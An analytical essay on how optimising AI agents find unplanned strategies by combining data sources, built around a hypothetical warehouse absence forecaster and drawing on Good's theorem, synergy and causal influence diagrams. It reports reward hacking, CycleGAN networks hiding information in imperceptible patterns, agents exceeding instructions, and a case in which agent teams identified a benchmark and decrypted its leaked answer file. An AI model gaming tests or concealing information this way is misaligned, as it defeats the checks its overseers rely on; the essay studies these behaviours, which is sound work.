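# Unplanned strategies in optimising AI agents: combining data sources in ways the designers did not anticipate

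## What does it mean for a strategy to be correct but ungoverned?

An AI system built to improve some number will sometimes improve it by a method that nobody designed. Researchers have long shared stories about this, many from games and simulations. It has become a practical concern now that companies give such systems access to their records and let them work out how to use those records. The following case is hypothetical but ordinary.

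A warehouse company asks an AI agent to forecast each evening which workers will be absent the next day, so that it can call in replacements. It instructs the agent to minimise forecast error. The agent may read the shift roster, which the operations department supplies for planning, and the door-badge log, which the security department supplies for building security. After a few weeks of experimenting, the agent compares the two and finds that workers whose exit time does not match their shift, such as someone who badges out at three from a shift that ends at five, are absent the next day unusually often. The agent begins to forecast from the mismatch, and its forecasts improve.

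Nobody at the company had thought of comparing badge times with shifts, and nobody had told the agent to do it or not to do it. It is hard to say what, if anything, has gone wrong, because the forecasts are good and the agent opened only files it had permission to open. But the agent now uses a building security log to predict which employees will stay at home, and nobody decided that it should.

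### The vocabulary

An *agent* is a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of an objective. There is no consensus on the definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), but agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reserves the word for systems in which a language model decides during the task which actions to take, how many and in what order. The broader definition also covers older programs that learned to play games by trial and error. The warehouse agent meets both definitions if a language model runs it.

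IMDA's guidance distinguishes an agent's *action-space*, the range of things it can do given its tools and permissions, from its *autonomy*, the degree to which it can decide how to go about the task. The warehouse agent has a tiny action-space, since it only reads two sets of records and issues a forecast, but it has a lot of freedom in how it produces that forecast. Engineers sometimes grant such freedom on purpose. In *Antenna Design at a Turning Point* (2026), agents built on Claude models designed antennas without a prescribed sequence of steps, and each agent could choose whether to use the available optimisation software.

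The *objective* is the measurable quantity that the agent is trained or told to maximise or minimise. Here it is forecast error, which is only a proxy for the fully staffed warehouse the company wants. A *data source* is any body of information the agent can read: the roster, the badge log, or in other settings a sensor, a website or another program's output. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools for agents and calls those that access and read data "perception tools". The warehouse agent needs only two of these tools.

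A *strategy* is the method by which the agent pursues its objective, including which data it uses and how. In the warehouse, the agent's strategy was to compare exit times with shifts and forecast from the mismatch. This was also an *emergent strategy*, meaning that the agent found it by learning, search or planning, and the designers neither programmed nor foresaw it. In AI, "emergent" can also describe abilities that appear abruptly as models grow, but that did not happen in the warehouse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of possible routes to catastrophe, uses the word as this section does, "without assuming an abrupt capability transition or a new form of agency".

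A strategy is *governed* when someone with the authority to allow, limit or forbid it has made a decision that covers it. A forbidden strategy therefore counts as governed. The decision can be general. If the head of security had ruled that badge data must never leave the security department, that ruling would have covered the mismatch strategy, even though the head of security had never imagined it. An emergent strategy can therefore be governed from the day the agent finds it. Planning a strategy doesn't make it governed either, since an engineer might write the same comparison into the forecasting software without asking anyone.

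Other writers use the word differently. For Kaptein and his co-authors, governing agents means striking the right balance between the tasks they complete and the legal, reputational and other costs of running them. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, ties governed agency to a mandate, a revocable authorisation that sets out what an agent may do on somebody's behalf. On that usage, an agent that does something its mandate excludes is ungoverned. In the sense that fits the warehouse, the same act is governed, because the company has decided to exclude it. An act is "ungoverned" in this sense when the company has made no decision about it, which doesn't imply that the agent did anything wrong.

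### Why surprise is a poor guide

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an observer cannot tell from a strategy's novelty whether something has gone wrong. An unfamiliar strategy may satisfy both the formal objective and everything its designers wanted, or it may earn its high score by exploiting a missing constraint, a weakness in the measurement, or an effect on the world that the measure ignores. It would be equally surprising in either case. They also caution against concluding from a high score alone that the agent did the intended task, or from an unexpected action alone that it has acquired some other goal.

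Their formal version of the worry makes the point more exact. Let Π be the set of strategies open to the agent, let S(π) be the score of a strategy π on the specified objective, and let A be the subset of Π that is acceptable under the stated human and safety criteria. The objective may be defective when

arg max S ⊄ A,

that is, when at least one of the top-scoring strategies is unacceptable. Whether anybody expected π appears nowhere in the condition. Nor does the condition predict that the agent will choose the bad strategy, since a tie-break, a permission or some other safeguard may stand in the way.

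Surprising strategies, both useful and unwanted, are on record. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unplanned solutions, most of them new and first-hand from the researchers involved. The best known comes from the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line of the board, a move players learn from childhood to make only on the third or fourth. Some onlookers assumed that the operator had misplaced the stone. AlphaGo won the game, and people now use the idea in their own play. The paper also describes a hypothetical household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and does so by hiding things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. This would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective while failing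 at what the designers wanted. The paper attributes both the breakthroughs and the exploits to the same process of optimisation.

The formula is harder to apply to the warehouse because it presupposes that somebody has already drawn the boundary of A. In Go, the rules draw it. A player may make any legal move, so Move 37 was both emergent and governed. For the robot, any householder can draw it on the spot. The warehouse's stated criteria don't cover comparing exit times with shifts, so the definition of A doesn't settle whether the strategy falls inside it, and the company has not decided. The comparison may be plainly harmless, or plainly an intrusion, whatever the company thinks, but that is a judgement about what the company ought to decide.

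### Scoring well and being approved

There are, then, two questions to ask about any strategy, and an answer to one does not supply an answer to the other.

| Strategy | Does it score well on the objective? | Has anyone with authority decided on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast absences from the roster alone, as planned | Less well | Yes, and allowed it |
| Forecast absences from the mismatch between exits and shifts | Yes | No |
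| The same, after the company bars badge data from staffing | Yes | Yes, and forbade it |
| AlphaGo's Move 37 | Yes | Yes, the rules of Go allow it |

The second row is the warehouse as first described, and it is the case that "correct but ungoverned" refers to. "Correct" means only the first "yes" in that row. The example assumes that the pattern is real and will last. This rules out a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts well in the available data for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. The example also assumes that no statute has already decided the matter for the company. Whether a real statute would do so is a separate legal question.

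In the third row, the company's ban does not change the accuracy of the forecasts. Likewise, another year of excellent forecasts would not turn the "no" in the second row into a "yes". Only a person can do that, and that person must first be asked. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes software that brings the question to a person when an agent attempts an action that nobody has defined. The software refuses the action, records the attempt, and shows it to an operator, who then decides whether to define the action. In the warehouse, it would have nothing to show, because the company has already defined and allowed both reading the roster and reading the log.

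### Malfunction, disobedience and misuse

People who hear the warehouse story often want to file it under a more familiar heading. None of the usual ones fits.

A malfunction involves something false or broken. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice among the failures of current systems. IMDA's guidance includes "erroneous actions", such as an agent booking an appointment on the wrong date. In a subtler case, from one of the antenna engineers' runs, defects in the simulation software produced misleading results, and the agent supplied a plausible explanation for them. The warehouse would have a malfunction too if the badge readers' clocks ran an hour slow and the agent mistook the false times for a pattern of early departures. In the case described, however, the records are accurate and the agent's inference from them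 is sound.

An agent can disobey only an instruction it has been given, and the warehouse agent had none on this point. IMDA defines "unauthorised actions" as those outside the agent's permitted scope or authority, such as proceeding without the human approval that company policy requires. Scientific American reported on a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, in which some agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

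An experiment in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) shows how easily an observer could confuse the two situations. Voroshilov simulated a small Hong Kong asset management firm with 415 invented contact records and had an agent send its quarterly updates. Each recipient had to be an existing client, be a professional investor, and have consented to marketing. In one condition, the agent's instructions included these three limits. In the other, they described it only as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting. A simulated manager then pressed the agent, in up to six messages, to reach more people. With the limits included, the agent contacted ineligible people in two of fifteen runs according to the paper's abstract, and in four of fifteen according to its results table. Without them, it did so in thirteen of fifteen runs, and in the worst run it wrote to 220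 people when only fourteen were eligible.

These are small numbers from a simulation, and the main comparison rests on a single model, but the gap is wide on either count. Hong Kong law forbade the emails in both conditions, so someone with authority had already decided the question, but nobody had told the agent. The warehouse case is different because nobody had made a decision. The two cases look the same to the agent, since its instructions don't cover the question in either one. Someone has to ask the people in charge whether a decision has been made.

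A closer concept is the "behavioral governance failure", which *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines as a case in which an agent stays entirely within its permissions yet violates the expectations of the person it acts for. The warehouse case would fit this definition if the employer expected badge data to stay with security, but managers may disagree about that. The operations manager may be delighted with the new forecasts and the head of security appalled. An unstated expectation is some evidence of what the employer would decide, but it is not a decision, and it is not good evidence when two managers hold opposite expectations.

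*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, for instance to attack critical infrastructure. The warehouse manager asked for accurate forecasts and wanted nothing else, so the agent's discovery was not misuse in this sense. A supervisor might later use the mismatch list to hound people who leave early, but that would be the supervisor's wrongdoing, separate from the agent's discovery.

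Shah and his co-authors distinguish three further areas of risk. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In mistakes, it causes harm without knowing that it will. Structural risks arise from interactions among many parties, with no single one at fault. They say that their list is not exhaustive. It does not cover the warehouse case because every item on it is defined in terms of harm, and the mismatch strategy is ungoverned whether or not it hurts anyone.

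The gap matters more for agents that choose their own tools than for a model with a fixed list of inputs, because whoever approves such a model has at least seen all its sources together. An agent that picks its sources as it works can combine two that no approver considered together, and, as Oswal and Cadeddu point out, nobody can list its actions beforehand by reading its code.

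## Why would an optimiser combine data that nobody told it to combine?

An ideal decision-maker never loses, on average, by looking at free information before it acts, and it gains whenever the information might change what it does. The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known proof in a 1967 note called "On the Principle of Total Evidence". He was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on everything he knows about a horse to one based only on its jockey, when each may be correct relative to its own evidence. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), the logician Janina Hosiasson had already published a version of the argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had written one that he never published.

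The theorem matters for the warehouse because training and search both favour higher scores, which pushes an agent towards what an ideal decision-maker would do with the same data. If an ideal forecaster would compare the roster with the badge log, training and search push a good optimiser towards making that comparison too, even if nobody suggested it.

### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent must choose one of several acts A₁, …, Aₛ, and the outcome depends on which of several hypotheses H₁, …, Hᵣ is true. Let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act Aⱼ when Hᵢ is true. Before choosing, the agent can make an observation, which will have exactly one of the results E₁, …, Eₜ. Define

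f(j,k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ,

which is what the cases with result Eₖ contribute to the expected utility of act Aⱼ. An agent that doesn't look has to pick one act for all the results, so it can expect at most maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k). An agent that looks can pick a different act for each result, and can expect Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k). The theorem states that

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k).

To see why, take the best act for the agent that doesn't look at the data. The agent that looks can choose that act or a better one after each result, so it does at least as well on every term of the sum. It does strictly better unless the original act stays optimal after every possible result. The inequality holds regardless of who collected the data or why.

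The theorem about gathering new evidence applies to the warehouse agent even though the agent already has permission to read both files. Good covered this case by treating the evidence one already holds as a record, and consulting the record as an observation like any other. It is therefore worth consulting the record until there is nothing left in it to read, as long as doing so uses practically no resources.

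Good's proof applies unchanged to forecasts, because a forecaster chooses among possible predictions and the scoring rule supplies the utilities. Schurz (2025) makes this argument in *The requirement of total evidence* to answer an old objection that the proof covers only practical choices, such as whether to take an umbrella.

### What the theorem assumes

Getting and processing the information must not use up anything the agent values. The agent must also revise its probabilities correctly and then choose the act that is best according to them. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, adds that what the agent learns must be true and that the different things it might learn must not overlap.

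Even then, the gain is only in expectation. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to her in any weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so she plans to stay in. If she learns that it isn't raining, the average for going out rises to 10, so she goes out. If it then turns out to be windy, she gets 6, whereas without the information she would have stayed in and got 8. Finding out whether it was raining was still worthwhile, since it raised her expected utility beforehand from 8 to about 9.3.

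This expectation uses the agent's own probabilities. If they are mistaken, the agent can expect a gain from every new source and never receive it. Hosiasson argued that a better-informed bettor never ends up with less if the bettor's probabilities equal the real frequencies of the events. Without that assumption, she could conclude only that the bettor's expected gains are at least as large.

Finally, looking must not itself change what the acts are worth. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (Schwarz 2021) describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who can first find out for free who the villain is, but doing so spoils the novel. In another case, a psychologist has put a dollar into whichever of two boxes she thinks an uninformed person would take. A note that is right nine times in ten about which box holds the dollar is worse than no note, because the uninformed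 person gets the dollar for certain.

Schurz doubts that cases like the one with the boxes refute the theorem. He argues that in these cases a past event determines which act the agent will choose, or how likely the agent is to choose it, and that it makes no sense to recommend the best act to an agent that may be unable to choose it. The warehouse example holds whether or not he is right, as long as the workers don't know about the comparison. If they heard that an odd exit time put them on a list of likely absentees, some would change when they badged out, and the pattern might disappear.

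### The warehouse in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how large the incentive could be. Suppose half the warehouse's workers are on an early shift and half on a late one, and exit times also fall into an early and a late group. A worker's exit time matches their shift in 90% of cases. The mismatches are split equally between people who leave a late shift early and people who leave an early shift late.

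| Shift (from the roster) | Exit (from the badge log) | Share of workers | Absent the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | 45% | 4% |
| Early | Late | 5% | 40% |
| Late | Early | 5% | 40% |
| Late | Late | 45% | 4% |

Overall, 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 40% = 7.6% of workers are absent. An agent that reads only the roster learns which shift a worker is on, but one in ten workers on each shift has a mismatch, so its forecast stays at 7.6% for everybody. The badge log alone is just as useless, because half the workers leave early and half leave late, and one in ten of each group has a mismatch.

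Suppose the company scores forecasts by squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened (1 for an absence, 0 otherwise). The best forecast is then the true probability p, and its expected error is p(1 − p). With either source alone, or with neither, that comes to 0.076 × 0.924 = 0.0702. An agent that reads both can forecast 4% for matches and 40% for mismatches, and its expected error is

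0.9 × (0.04 × 0.96) + 0.1 × (0.40 × 0.60) = 0.0586.

The error falls by about 17%. Nobody has to tell the agent that badge times are useful, because minimising the error is enough to favour methods that use both files over methods that use only one.

Whether the agent has an incentive to combine data also depends on the objective. If the company had asked for the smallest absolute error, a miss of 0.4 would count four times as much as a miss of 0.1, instead of sixteen times. Under a linear score like this, as Schurz notes, it is best to round each probability to 0 or 1. Even a worker with a mismatch is more likely than not to turn up, so the best forecast is 0 for everyone, and the expected error is 0.076 with or without the badge log. This is the equality case of Good's theorem, because the same act is optimal whatever the agent finds. The agent would therefore have no incentive to combine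 anything, even with the same records, permissions and workers.

### Synergy

Information that two sources give together and neither gives alone is *synergy*. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to measure it, which has become known as partial information decomposition. It starts from mutual information, written I(X;Y), which is the average amount by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y, in bits. With two sources X₁ and X₂, they divide the total into a redundant part that both sources supply, a unique part from each, and a synergistic part:

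I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Unq₁ + Unq₂ + Syn

I(X₁;Y) = Red + Unq₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Unq₂

These three equations have four unknowns, so solving them requires a definition of redundancy. To calculate it, Williams and Beer take each possible outcome of Y, find the least information that either source provides about it, and average over the outcomes. Other researchers have since proposed measures that can divide the same total differently, as the survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) explains. An older quantity, interaction information, needs no such definition because it is the difference between synergy and redundancy, but it can be negative and does not separate the two.

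The warehouse figures give the same answer under any measure that keeps the four parts non-negative. Neither file alone gives any information about absence, so the left-hand sides of the last two equations are zero, and so are the redundant and unique parts. All of the information is synergy, about 0.073 bits out of the 0.388 bits of uncertainty about whether a given worker will be absent. Williams and Beer's own example, the exclusive-or function, has the same structure. It is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they agree, and both results remain equally likely until the second input is known. A mismatch is the exclusive-or of shift and exit time, and it makes absence more likely but not certain.

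Most real pairs of sources are probably less extreme. Williams and Beer also analyse a variable that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, where one source reveals whether it is 2 and the other whether it is 1. They find a third of a bit of unique information in each source, 0.585 bits of redundancy and a third of a bit of synergy. An agent would have reason to use either source alone, and a further reason to use both.

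Synergy in the data doesn't guarantee that combining sources will help the agent. When the company scores by absolute error, the 0.073 bits of synergy remain, but they can't improve the forecast.

### Drawing the agent's incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a *causal influence diagram* to represent an agent's situation and work out which variables the agent has reason to use. A decision node stands for something the agent chooses, a utility node for what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes (which the paper calls "structure nodes") for everything else. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly influences the second, and the arrows never form a loop. An arrow into a decision means the agent sees that variable before it chooses.

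One plausible diagram for the warehouse needs a chance node for whatever upsets a worker's routine, such as an illness or a problem at home. Call it disruption. The diagram then contains the path

shift → exit time ← disruption → absence → accuracy ← forecast

with further arrows into the forecast from whichever of shift and exit time the agent observes. The forecast is the decision and accuracy is the utility.

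An observation is *material* if deleting its arrow into the decision would lower the best score the agent can attain. A variable the agent doesn't yet observe has value of information if it would be material once an arrow was added from it to the decision. Once the warehouse agent reads both files, each is material, because removing either one would return the expected error to 0.0702.

The shape of the diagram is often enough to show that a variable is useless. The test is *d-separation*, which determines whether one variable can provide information about another, given what the agent already knows. It involves tracing every path between the two, ignoring the direction of the arrows, to see whether it is blocked. Observing the middle of a chain blocks the path, and so does observing a common cause of two variables. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives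 using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. It sees the person's step count, which depends on physical activity, and an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count. The estimate adds nothing, because its only connection to physical activity is through the step count, which the system already has.

By contrast, when two variables have a common effect, the path through it is blocked until someone observes that effect or something it influences. For example, either a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm. Learning of an earthquake normally doesn't change the probability of a burglary, but once the alarm has rung, it makes a burglary less likely because the earthquake could explain the alarm. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are d-separated, and neither gives any further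 information about the other.

Theorem 9 of *Agent Incentives* turns this into a criterion. Let D be the decision, U the utility nodes that D can influence, and Pa the variables the agent observes before deciding. Consider any variable X that does not itself depend on D. The diagram *admits* value of information for X if and only if

X is not d-separated from U, given D and all of Pa except X.

### Admitting value and having it

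The criterion treats the two warehouse files differently. Shift is connected to absence only through exit time, which is a common effect of shift and disruption. That path is blocked until the agent sees the exit time, so the roster alone is useless whatever the percentages are.

The diagram has an open path from exit time to absence through disruption, even when the agent cannot see the roster. It therefore allows the badge log to have value of information on its own, although with the figures above that value was zero.

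The two statements are compatible. A diagram admits value of information for a variable if *some* set of probabilities that fits the diagram would make it valuable, but whether the variable has value of information in a particular model depends on that model's actual probabilities. The badge log alone has none here because the two shifts are equally large, which makes the clues cancel. If 70% of the workers were on the late shift, the diagram would be the same, but about 21% of early exits would be mismatches, against under 5% of late exits. The log alone would then change the forecast to 11.4% for people who left early and 5.6% for people who left late.

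A reviewer who tested the badge log alone at this warehouse would correctly report that it didn't help to predict absence, but the report would stop being a good guide once the agent could also read the roster. The diagram would have given the reviewer some warning, because it shows that the log could be useful with or without the roster, but the reviewer couldn't have learned from it whether the log actually was useful.

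Synergy also plays a part in the proof of the theorem. Proving that the criterion can't be tightened requires building, for every diagram that passes it, a set of probabilities that makes the variable X valuable. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) reviews the construction. Where the connecting path runs through common effects, the construction makes each of them the exclusive-or of its two causes. The agent must then combine all its observations to recover the one bit it needs, and without X it can only guess.

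### How an optimal predictor comes to respond to race

In the main example of *Agent Incentives*, a university uses a model to predict the grades of new students. The university wants accurate predictions that don't treat people differently according to gender or race. The model sees each student's gender and high school. In this hypothetical cohort, race influences which high school a student attends, the school influences the quality of their education, and their education determines their university grade. Gender has no effect on grades.

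The criterion shows that gender is not useful to the model, while the school may well be. Less obviously, race also has no value of information in the diagram, because it adds nothing about the grade once the model has the school. An optimal model would therefore gain nothing by looking up race, which might seem reassuring.

The predictions can still depend on race, so the reassurance would be false. Everitt and Carey's group define a *response incentive* on a variable as a situation in which, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would change the decision in at least some circumstances. By Theorem 12, a diagram admits a response incentive on a variable exactly when a route along the arrows still leads from the variable to the decision after deleting the arrows into the decision from observations that fail the d-separation criterion. Deleting gender's arrow removes its only route.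 The route from race through high school to predicted grade remains, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race. If the school helps to predict grades in the way the diagram allows, an optimal predictor will give some applicants a different forecast than it would have given had their race been different.

The model uses the school because schooling affects grades, not as a code for race, but race still influences its predictions through the school. Everitt and colleagues note that withholding the school would remove the response incentive, although race would then become useful to the model if it had access to it.

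In the warehouse diagram, the same test identifies disruption, which has a path to the forecast through exit time. An optimal forecaster that reads both files therefore responds to illnesses and family troubles that neither file records.

Schurz is more optimistic that a predictor can use all the evidence and still be fair. A woodworking factory, for example, might be hiring for a job that takes great physical strength. If it measures each applicant's strength directly, along with the other things the job requires, sex becomes irrelevant to the prediction, because it is linked to job performance only through these direct causes. His remedy is therefore to give the predictor more information rather than less. He concedes that this fails when the employer cannot observe the direct causes, because an ideal predictor will then use sex and be unfair to some strong women.

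In principle, the remedy would also work in the warehouse. If the agent knew exactly what had disrupted each worker's day, the mismatch would add no information. But the company would have to collect facts about its workers' health and home lives, and many workers would surely prefer that the agent keep using the mismatch.

### Several decisions, and learners that fall short

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria don't measure how strong an incentive is, and that someone must already know which variables influence which. The second limit is a particular problem for unplanned combinations, because a person who had never connected badge times with staffing would probably leave them out of the diagram. The diagram could include every source the agent can read, but then a great many variables would admit value of information, and the criterion would be useful mainly for ruling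 out the rest.

The 2021 results also cover only a single decision. That is enough for a fixed forecasting model, but an agent that chooses which file to open and then what to forecast makes at least two. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, proved the first complete criterion for several decisions. It requires, roughly, that the agent remember what matters from its earlier decisions. Their method removes useless information arrows one at a time, because removing one can make another useless. A variable can have value if its arrow remains at the end. They left response incentives with several decisions to later work.

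Agents that forget are harder to analyse. For such agents, Carey and colleagues proved only part of what a complete criterion would need. This gap matters for language-model agents that lose track of early steps in a long task.

Other researchers have used the diagrams in different ways. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, applies a related single-decision criterion to each action separately to show which later events the agent has an incentive to control. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes versions for several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses the single-agent form, to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.

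These criteria and Good's theorem all describe optimal policies. A real learner has to estimate its probabilities from finite data, and extra inputs can make its forecasts worse. This need not be much of an obstacle when the pattern is as strong as the one in the warehouse. If 200 people work there, about 20 have a mismatch on a given day, so the agent sees roughly 400 mismatches in 20 working days. About 160 of those would be followed by an absence, compared with the 30 expected from the overall absence rate.

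However, the agent would have to make the comparison first, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. If it tried its sources one at a time and kept only those that reduced the error, it would discard both the roster and the badge log.

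## How does an agent come upon a combination its designers did not plan?

The warehouse agent can find the mismatch between shifts and exit times only if it uses both files together before the score has rewarded it for doing so. This can happen in at least three ways. A search can try many candidates and keep those that score best, gradient training can adjust a network that takes in both files at once, or a language model can think of the combination while it works on the task. How early a designer could notice the strategy depends on which of these produced it.

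### Trial and error over many candidates

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate, without the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the rate. Layzell plugged ten transistors into a board of programmable switches and used a genetic algorithm to choose the switch settings. The computer set up each candidate circuit on the real board, sampled its output 20 times over two milliseconds, and scored it. It then made new candidates by combining the settings of high scorers, and carried the best existing ones over unchanged.

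For any output above 60 Hz, the score was

a + k (m/M)(T − |T − f|),

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency, m and M the lowest and highest frequencies in the sample, T the target of 25 kHz, and k a constant. A circuit therefore scored well if its signal was strong, steady and close to the target.

Layzell included the first term because of a difficulty much like the one with the roster and the badge log. A network of transistors oscillates only under precise conditions, which random settings almost never produce. His preliminary runs, which rewarded only oscillation, confirmed this. He therefore rewarded any output, even noise, so that the search had something to improve on from the start.

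Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But when the researchers examined some high-scoring circuits with an oscilloscope, they found a weak output whose frequency jumped about. These circuits were apparently amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which happened to stay steady long enough to score well. The circuit board's metal tracks acted as the aerial, though nobody had thought of them as a component or listed radio waves as an input.

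Other circuits had equally odd dependencies. Some stopped working when the researchers unplugged the oscilloscope, and others when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), an earlier collection of such stories, describes a circuit that worked only at the temperature of the laboratory where it had evolved.

A designer who studied the formula could have noticed that it rewards a steady 25 kHz signal from any source, but would have found it much harder to guess that the signal would come from the computers in the room. Once the search was running, the computer had every candidate's switch settings, but it is hard to recognise a radio from a list of settings, and the scores suggested that the search was succeeding. Even the real oscillators remained partly unexplained. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance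 the researchers expected to find in the circuit failed to oscillate.

The same kind of search would be easier to follow in the warehouse if each candidate were a readable rule that named the files it used. The designers could then see the combination when the search first tried it, before it was selected. To find it, they would have to look through the candidates, most of which would be useless.

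### Gradient training

Gradient training keeps only the latest version of a network rather than a list of candidates. A neural network has many adjustable values, called weights, and the training program repeatedly works out how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts them all together. A network that receives both shift and exit time doesn't have to choose between them, but it needs a layer in which the two can interact. A model that only adds their separate contributions cannot represent the warehouse mismatch, because the average effect of each one alone is zero.

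A combination that arises this way exists only in the weights. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found a striking example in a system that translates between two kinds of image. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs. Training imposed two conditions:

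- The output of each network had to look like a real image of its kind, as judged by a further network trained to spot fakes.
- Translating an image there and back had to return the original, so training reduced the error ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖ for photographs x and maps y.

F had learned to add a faint, fine-grained pattern to the map, and G had learned to read it. The designers had hoped that the map's visible content, such as the buildings, would carry what G needed. But when the researchers gave F a new photograph of a white roof with a pattern of black dots, G reproduced the dots in exactly the right places, although F's map showed only plain grey there.

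Boosting the contrast made the extra pattern visible. The researchers also added random noise to the maps. Variation of about three brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to see, did almost as much damage to the reconstruction as any amount of noise could, and so did saving the map as an ordinary compressed JPEG. Smooth, blotchy noise did little harm, which suggests that most of the information was in the faint pattern rather than in the visible map. Dharna and colleagues, who retell the case, treat it as collusion between two networks and a form of reward hacking.

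A designer could have predicted part of this before training began. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, because a map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of each tree. No ordinary map could contain enough information to rebuild the photograph, so a very good reconstruction was a sign that the information was travelling some other way. Chu and colleagues remark that this makes the strategy less surprising than it first seems. But a designer couldn't have worked out from this reasoning where the information would be hidden. The researchers found that out by experimenting on the finished system.

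The warehouse company would be in a similar position with a trained network. The list of inputs would show only that the network could compare badge times with shifts. To learn whether it did, someone would have to change one input while holding the other fixed and see whether the forecast changed.

### Planning during the task

A language-model agent can arrive at a combination without a score to guide it. BrowseComp is a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic ran its model Claude Opus 4.6 on it, both as a single agent and as a team. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a team in which a coordinator with no tools of its own assigned work to other agents that could search the web, open pages and run code.

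The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports that in two of 1,266 problems, a team of AI agents worked out that it was probably taking a test, identified which one, and obtained the answers. It did this by combining the test's published software with a copy of the encrypted answer file publicly available on another site. This is a nearly pure case of synergy, because neither source was any use for finding the answers without the other.

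Synergy hinders a search that keeps only what has already improved the score, but it needn't hinder a planner. The model could reason from general knowledge that a strangely specific question might come from a test, and that tests often have published answers. It could therefore look for one source because it expected the other to exist. A language model in charge of the warehouse forecasts might compare badge times with shifts, as a manager would, because someone who goes home early may be ill.

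The agents didn't start with this plan. In one of the two problems, they first processed about 30 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and ran hundreds of unsuccessful searches in twelve languages. They used an ordinary web search to check the answer they eventually obtained. In the other problem, they submitted the answer directly. The Decoder reports 16 further problems in which the model tried the same strategy and failed for technical reasons.

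The article also gives rates of 0.87% for the team and 0.24% for a single agent, apparently as measures of how often this happened. Those figures match a broader count in the system card, in which Anthropic flagged 11 of the team's solutions and 3 from the best single-agent set-up as "unintended". These are 0.87% and 0.24% of 1,266. The 3 exclude any caught by an earlier check, so the comparison between team and single agent is rough. When Anthropic blocked the leaking sources and reran the 11 problems, the team still answered 8 correctly, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

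It is debatable whether any rule covered the strategy. The Decoder reports that Anthropic did not regard it as a safety failure, because nobody had told the model to limit its search. But the company already had a list of blocked sources and a procedure for detecting what it called cheating, so it had decided, at least in general, against the use of leaked answers. On that reading, the case resembles that of the simulated asset manager in Hong Kong, where a rule existed but the agent hadn't been told about it.

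Agents often come across answers with much less planning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested web-research agents on six sets of medical questions and found leaks in all of them. For one older set, the main agent they studied could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. They estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. Many of the pages with leaks were exam-preparation sites and forums, which an agent might reasonably visit while looking for medical information.

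Before a run like the two on BrowseComp, designers have no strategy to inspect, because the model uses its existing knowledge and skills to form a plan in response to a particular question and series of failures. During the run, the plan can be much easier to read than a circuit or a set of weights, because the agent writes down its reasoning, searches and programs. A person following along could have seen the change of approach before the answer arrived. However, following 30 million tokens is much harder, so most companies will probably rely on detecting such strategies afterwards.

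### Sixteen agents with the same start

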